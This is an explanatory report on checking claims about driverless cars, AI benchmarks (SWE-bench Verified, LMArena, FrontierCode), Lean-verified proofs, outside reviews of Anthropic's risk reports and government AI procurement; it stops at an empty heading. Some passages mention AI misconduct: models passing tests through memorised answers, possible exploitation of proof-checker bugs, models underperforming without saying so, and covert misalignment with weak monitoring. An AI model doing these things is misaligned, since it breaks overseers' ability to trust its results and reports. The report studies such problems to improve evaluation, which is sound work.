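The last column gives how far a company would have to drive for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that driverless cars match the human injury rate takes about a seventieth of the miles needed for the death rate. The same fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in two months.

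These figures rest on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed, which makes the task look easier than it is. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Many crashes also go unreported, 60% by one estimate cited in the report.

California's 50,000 driverless miles are far too few to support any of these comparisons. If a car drives that far without a reported crash, its true crash rate could still be about 32 times the human rate. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would have a 39% chance of driving that far without a reported crash. The earlier 50,000 miles with a safety driver add little evidence about crashes, because the driver is there to prevent them. Engineers can, however, simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

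Driving the required miles can therefore show that a car is very unsafe, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the rest of the safety case. Simulations and track tests can repeat the same dangerous situation thousands of times, which road tests cannot do, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of. Kalra and Paddock recommend these methods but expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

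### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent company, now has enough miles for a serious comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault. It publishes the reductions, from which these approximate numbers of crashes follow:

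| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Three crashes is a small number, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about nine, would be 85% below the human figure. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common than with human drivers, those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less common, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less common.

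The total distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. If none of the three or so crashes in that category killed anyone, the upper limit on the death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national human rate. If each killed one person, the limit is 2.9. Even if Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths, the company would need about 580 million miles for a good chance of proving it. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths very likely, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to prove it from mileage alone.

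The result also depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Waymo has used rates for surface streets, since motorways have fewer crashes per mile and including them would make city drivers look safer than they are. Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is four, but a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5.2. Waymo's (2025) data files include a "dynamic benchmark" that makes this kind of adjustment.

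An obvious criticism is that Waymo chose the benchmark and has much to gain from the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

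That is a smaller reduction than Waymo reports, but the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including many in which nobody was hurt. The results also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one. This may reflect only a few crashes, since Austin accounted for 8% of Waymo's miles by mid-2026. But the variation is a reason not to assume that the average will hold in the next city, just as a sepsis alarm's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy at a particular hospital.

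In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Hughes (2026) was sceptical even of the independent study, because data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This limits the safety claim to those roads, but doesn't weaken it for the people who live near them.

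The benchmark is also an average human driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. Drunk driving was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock used, so a passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober taxi driver gains less than the average reduction in risk. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and some of the reduction in injuries may come from better airbags and bodywork. These factors could explain part of an 82% reduction, but the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for them to explain all of it. Waymo therefore has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people in the cities where it has driven most, although it could gather nearly all of that evidence only after the cars were on the road.

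### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Waymo needed millions of miles of driving to support its claim, but the owner's manual was enough to check what Tesla's product names seemed to imply. In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers by selling features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" that needed constant human supervision. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla had broken state law and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in California for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It avoided the suspension, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

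The case took more than three years and changed what Tesla called its software without changing how well it drove. In that respect it resembles the FTC's cases against Workado and Evolv. But California's rule is stricter than the duty to substantiate claims, because favourable test results are not enough. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bars a company from advertising a car as autonomous unless the car meets the legal definition and the company had a permit when it made the car. The rule covers any term likely to make a reasonably prudent person believe that a car is autonomous.

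The names matter because a system that needs constant supervision falls outside the permit rules. Its maker can sell it without a safety case or 100,000 test miles, on the assumption that the customer will watch the road and correct its mistakes. A customer who believes the name may stop watching. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) warned that words such as "autopilot" often fail to explain what a system can and can't do, and that a vehicle may be safe only if the person inside is ready to take over. Even if Tesla's supervised software is very good, its safety record with attentive drivers can't show how safe it would be without them.

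### Data that companies collect for regulators

Companies give regulators a lot of data about automated driving. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such data can be accurate and useful for spotting problems but still unsuitable for comparing systems.

California's disengagement reports show how hard it can be to compare companies' test results. For years, companies testing driverless cars in the state had to report how often the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. If one company reports ten disengagements in 100,000 miles downtown and another reports two in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, the second may have better software or just easier roads. Ranking companies by these numbers would also penalise a company for telling its safety drivers to take over early, which is what a careful company should do. California's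 Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports describe each company's activity and are not meant for comparing companies.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. A company with thousands of cars will usually report more crashes than one with ten, even if its cars are much safer. Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. A robotaxi operator can check its own cars' sensors after every bump, whereas a carmaker may not hear about a minor crash in a customer's car. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash.

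Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses such data for a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" setting out what the comparison assumes. For the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, the contract would have to address five questions:

- **Outcome:** Do injury crashes measure the kind of safety that the claim is about?
- **Exposure:** How many miles did Waymo and the human drivers each cover?
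- **Conditions:** Did they drive on similar roads, and to which places does the claim apply?
- **Recording:** Would a crash that appears in Waymo's records also appear in the human ones?
- **Control:** Who chose the benchmark, and who else can check the data?

Waymo's comparison does fairly well on the first three. The fourth is harder, because people often don't report minor crashes. Unless researchers correct for this, human drivers look safer than they are, which counts against Waymo. The comparison is weakest on the fifth. Waymo knows exactly where and how far its cars have driven, and Lin and colleagues accept that a good comparison may be impossible without the operator's help. They recommend openness about methods, controlled access to data and independent replication. The IIHS study shows why replication is useful. It supported Waymo's general conclusion but also revealed how much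 the results varied between cities.

The paper makes an argument about method and does not test whether such contracts would prevent bad comparisons. Still, the distinction is useful in judging California's new reporting rules. Companies with deployment permits must now report each car's total miles every quarter, as well as crashes and cars stuck in traffic. If the DMV publishes these figures, outsiders can calculate each company's crashes per mile, but they can't tell whether one company drove on harder roads, because the mileage rule requires only totals.

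### Releasing the cars in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that pilot studies might be essential before widespread use, and that regulators should plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence came in. Staged release can work because minor crashes usually give a warning before anyone dies. Suppose a new car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in every respect. On average, it would cause:

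| Miles driven | Reported crashes | Reported injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 19 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1,900 | 770 | 11 |

Human drivers would have about two reported crashes in a million miles, so 19 would clearly show a problem. A regulator that stopped the fleet at that point would have about a 90% chance of acting before the first death. If it let the company expand to 100 million miles before checking, about 11 people would die.

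The method works less well for smaller differences. A car only 20% more dangerous than a human driver could cover tens of millions of miles before its crash record showed the difference. Staged release can also miss a fault that causes few minor crashes but is deadly when it occurs, such as a failure to recognise an overturned truck. The safety case is the main protection against such faults, because engineers can test for them directly.

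California's stages also end too early. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet when it sees a problem, but the deployment rules don't tie fleet size to evidence of safety. The DMV could instead allow a company one million miles with paying passengers, then ten million, then a hundred million, and compare its crashes with a suitable human benchmark before each increase. A safe car would pass the early checks quickly, since a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night covers a million miles in about 17 days.

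Delaying driverless cars can lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in widespread use would learn faster and become safer sooner. In *The Enemy of Good*, RAND researchers modelled the effect of waiting for large safety gains before allowing widespread use. They found no scenario in which waiting saved lives in the long term, and some in which it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from cars that are already somewhat safer than people. It is much weaker for a new company's car, because nobody yet knows whether that car is safer, and Waymo's good record isn't evidence about its competitors' cars.

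Passengers can decide whether to get into a driverless car, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can't opt out of sharing the road with it. California requires companies to show that they can pay up to $5 million in damages during testing, and to provide proof of financial cover for deployment too. This helps people injured in a crash if they can show that the company was responsible. Kalra and Paddock suggest sharing liability in pilot programmes among developers, insurers, the government and consumers. There is a good case for the developer to carry most of it, because it decides when to expand, knows the most about the risks and earns the fares. People in the first cities also take a greater risk than those in later ones, who benefit from evidence from the earlier driving.

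## AI laboratories' claims about coding and mathematics

AI laboratories usually support their claims about a new model's ability with benchmark scores. Readers have to trust that the test was sound and that the model hadn't already seen the answers. A mathematical proof written in a language that computers can check requires much less trust, because anyone with a large enough computer can confirm that it is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

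### How SWE-bench Verified grades code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each is based on an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature, that the project's programmers later resolved. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that grade it. The fix has to pass all the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass on the old code and are used to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

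OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many unfair problems. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500. Laboratories then routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified when they released new models.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the scores

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

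The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the issue didn't mention. In one problem, the project's programmers had written a function called "get_annotation", and the tests loaded it by that name, so a model that fixed the fault but gave its function a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a perfect programmer could score no more than 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them suggests that it used information from its training data. The tests for that problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning mentioned that, according to the project's release notes, a later version had introduced it. The projects are public, and AI companies train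 models on public code.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole rise in the best score over those six months. That doesn't prove that memory caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved many of the same problems. But the two faults make each other worse, because a good programmer who doesn't know the hidden detail fails a flawed test, while a model that remembers it passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect only a better memory of the test. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to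 do the same. The research group Epoch AI, which also runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Code that passes every test can still be bad. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. A model with a score of 60% might therefore have produced acceptable changes for only about 30% of the problems. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments from the maintainer and try again.

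The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades a code change on whether a maintainer would accept it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for the first version based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the grading in that version combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria. A change has to fix the fault without breaking anything else, build cleanly and follow the project's conventions. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the company's comparison.

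This is closer to what a software company needs to know, but the grade still only predicts what a maintainer would do. Cognition sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the results. Creating 100 good tasks at 40 hours each takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of one programmer's work, and if the answers become public, future models may learn them.

### Chatbot leaderboards

A leaderboard based on votes has no fixed answers to leak. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win a share of votes equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

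In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. When LMArena later ranked the released version, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

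Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. The site let companies do this and publish only the best result. If all 27 variants were equally good, but chance gave each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Later votes should gradually remove this error. They won't remove the advantage of picking the variant that voters like best, but that is ordinary product development if the company then releases the same variant. Meta released a different one.

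The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which the companies could use for training. To test how much this might help, the researchers trained a small model on varying amounts of such data. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site's operators objected that this was a different test with an AI judge, and that any developer could ask to try out models before release. The objection about the test is fair, because the experiment doesn't show how far anyone's position on the leaderboard would move. Even honest votes are a limited measure of ability, since people may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one.

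### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, and each step follows from the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that such proofs have so many steps that people generally need a computer to check them. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

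Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel therefore checks a proof, however long, by checking that each object has the right type. It checks an AI's proof the same way as a professor's, regardless of how trustworthy the author is or how plausible the argument looks.

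Lean proofs usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Formalising a proof used to be very slow. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. Strong evidence in mathematics has therefore become much easier to produce.

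### Confirming the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is large enough. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. If true, this has consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

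On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

Computers checked it within about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who develop and use Lean certified the proof as correct after answering four questions:

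| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement |
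| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first answer is especially convincing because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

Lean lets people declare any statement as an axiom, so a dishonest or careless author could also "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. To check for this, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed every axiom that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones.

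Using several checkers guards against errors in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI try this without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as does nearly all mathematics. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

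Five days after the release, colleagues of Alpöge at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed six checkers in five hours. Rubinstein also published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the checks.

None of this required trusting Anthropic. But the proof shows only that Alpöge and Claude succeeded once. It does not show how often Claude fails on problems of this kind or how much of the work was Alpöge's. To show a success rate, a laboratory would have to choose a set of problems in advance and report every attempt.

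### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A programmer might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", forgetting that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

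In that case nobody could prove the faulty version, so the mistake would be noticed. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is more worrying. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so this isn't deception, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered its main result.

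An expert can usually check a theorem's statement easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody has vetted. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that it had been proved. That is reasonable evidence, since a random error in a definition would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but it is much weaker than the evidence that the statement of the Riemann proof was right.

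People also want to understand a proof, which takes longer than checking it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to the argument had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright, though the Lean proof does not have these gaps.

The same approach can work for software if someone can state precisely what a program should do. A requirement such as "a maintainer would be happy with this code" seems very hard to state formally, so buyers will still need tests and human judgement for most programming work.

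### When the answer key is wrong

Tests can make a model look worse than it is, as SWE-bench Verified did when it rejected correct code. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in physics. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. Each had an answer that the researchers could check automatically but a model could not easily guess, such as a number with several decimal places.

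With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five models got 21. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions all matched Astra's answers.

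Suppose five of 50 reference answers are wrong. A perfect model would score 90%, and a weaker model that made the same mistakes as the experts who wrote the answers could score higher. As models become more capable than the people who write the tests, a mismatch between a model's answer and the key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Testers therefore need to re-examine the key whenever a strong model's answer differs from it, which takes the expert time that automatic grading was supposed to save. A Lean proof avoids this problem because it needs no answer key.

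Each model attempted the problems only once under each set of conditions, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate between about 89% and nearly 100%. The problems were also well defined, whereas physicists first have to find a question worth asking, which Chandra and colleagues think current models still do poorly. A high score on *TheoPhysEval* therefore supports the claim that a model can do a physicist's calculations, but not the broader claim that it can do all of a physicist's work.

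A score may also be too low because a model can do worse work than it is capable of without saying so.

### Whether coding assistants save time

Buyers of coding assistants mainly want to know whether they will save time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

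The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% longer). Even after the trial, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Customer surveys are therefore poor evidence that a tool saves time.

The 19% figure comes from models that are long out of date and from programmers who already knew their projects very well, so they probably had the least to gain from AI. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

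METR considered even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most. METR therefore decided to redesign the study. A trial like this is much easier to run before people depend on a tool, which is a practical reason for companies to test early.

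### What outside evaluators can verify

Laboratories also make claims about what their models can't or won't do, which are harder to check than claims about coding speed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In it, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

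In October, METR published an outside review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

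A reviewer who has only the company's report can check whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but not whether the company left something out. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Such reviews can also lead a company to change its claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

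More access helps outside evaluators. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have. The company also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic provides this access voluntarily, but some bills on testing before release would require outside evaluation.

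In November METR published two documents based on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators ought to be able to make disagreements like this public.

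Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was allowed to describe in general terms what was missing. But anyone relying on the assessment has to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can download it and run the checks.

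Even full access would not remove the uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Anthropic's numbered claims come closer to this, but most are about probabilities, and a year without a disaster would not show that "very unlikely" was correct. For now, the company could give a second group of evaluators the same access as METR and have each group write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. Any disagreement would at least show the public how much the conclusions depend on the choice of evaluators.

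## How public bodies check AI systems before buying them

A city that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions often lacks the expertise to judge the vendor's technical claims and has no access to its private data, so it usually starts by asking the vendor questions. METR's evaluators had that expertise when they reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic later gave them private data.

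### What vendors disclose when asked

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, has a standard form called the AI FactSheet. Vendors use it to answer 23 open-ended questions about their AI systems, including what data the developer trained the system on and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms, but it mainly checks that vendors have answered the questions, not that the answers are accurate.

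In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers independently scored the sheets on four topics and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the information was true.

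Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on that topic. They disclosed much less about performance. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Some of the others gave a figure but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat a test or compare two products on the same cases. One vendor reported a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

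Vendors gave two main reasons for not telling governments more about their systems. One was that public records laws could let competitors read whatever a vendor disclosed. A vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". The other was that many vendors build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on.

Both reasons plausibly explain why vendors leave questions about training data and design unanswered, but they explain missing performance results much less well. A vendor can publish its error rate without revealing how it achieved that rate. A vendor that builds on GPT-4 can test its own product without knowing anything about OpenAI's training data. A better explanation may be that many vendors see the form as advertising. The coalition's registry works as a searchable marketplace, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet.

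Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who does the reviewing, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

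This advice is sensible, but the evidence that conversations lead to better disclosure comes from interviews with people who use the form, some of whom described good experiences. The researchers did not track purchases to see what buyers eventually learned. A public body can make the conversation more productive by refusing to proceed until the vendor supplies test results or agrees to a test.

### What US federal agencies have to do

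American federal agencies can't rely on a vendor's answers alone when an AI system will affect people's rights or safety. The White House budget office (OMB) set out their duties in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, and health. Uses presumed to be high-impact include diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, and helping police to identify suspects or find weapons.

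Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it has to take three steps:

1. Test the system in a way that reflects the results expected in real use.
2. Write an impact assessment, which covers the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the suitability of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Have someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system review the assessment, and have an official sign to accept the risk.

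Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep people in charge of it. Where appropriate, the agency must also let the public comment and let those affected appeal.

An agency must test an AI system even if the vendor keeps the code, model or data secret. It can, for example, send queries to the system and check the answers, or give the vendor test cases and get the results back. The first method is better because a vendor that runs the test itself could correct mistakes by hand or adjust the product to suit the test cases. If an agency has to use the second method, it should at least withhold the correct answers from the vendor.

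The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy. This is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from medical diagnosis to translation, but it means an agency can test a system, get poor results and still accept the risk. The agency also doesn't have to publish the results.

An agency can avoid the requirements by deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must recertify each waiver every year. Agencies must publish a summary of each such decision and waiver, with reasons, as far as the law allows.

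Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. The agency should let affected people opt out where possible and follow the normal requirements where practicable. Some exemption makes sense because a pilot can help show whether a system works. But the memorandum doesn't specify how large or long a pilot may be, so an agency could expose many people to a system before completing the tests.

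Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the rules for high-impact AI, and they have to stop using any system that doesn't comply. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* applies the rules to hiring. It tells agencies to follow the minimum practices or request a waiver, and gives an example of how to justify one. This guidance is evidence that officials were preparing to comply, but not that any agency has tested its hiring software.

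The memorandum requires agencies to publish a compliance plan, an annual list of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers. Outsiders could use these documents to identify an agency that had ignored the rules altogether, but not to judge whether its tests were any good. To make that possible, agencies would also have to publish how many cases they tested, how they chose them and how many the system got wrong.

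### What independent tests show about face recognition

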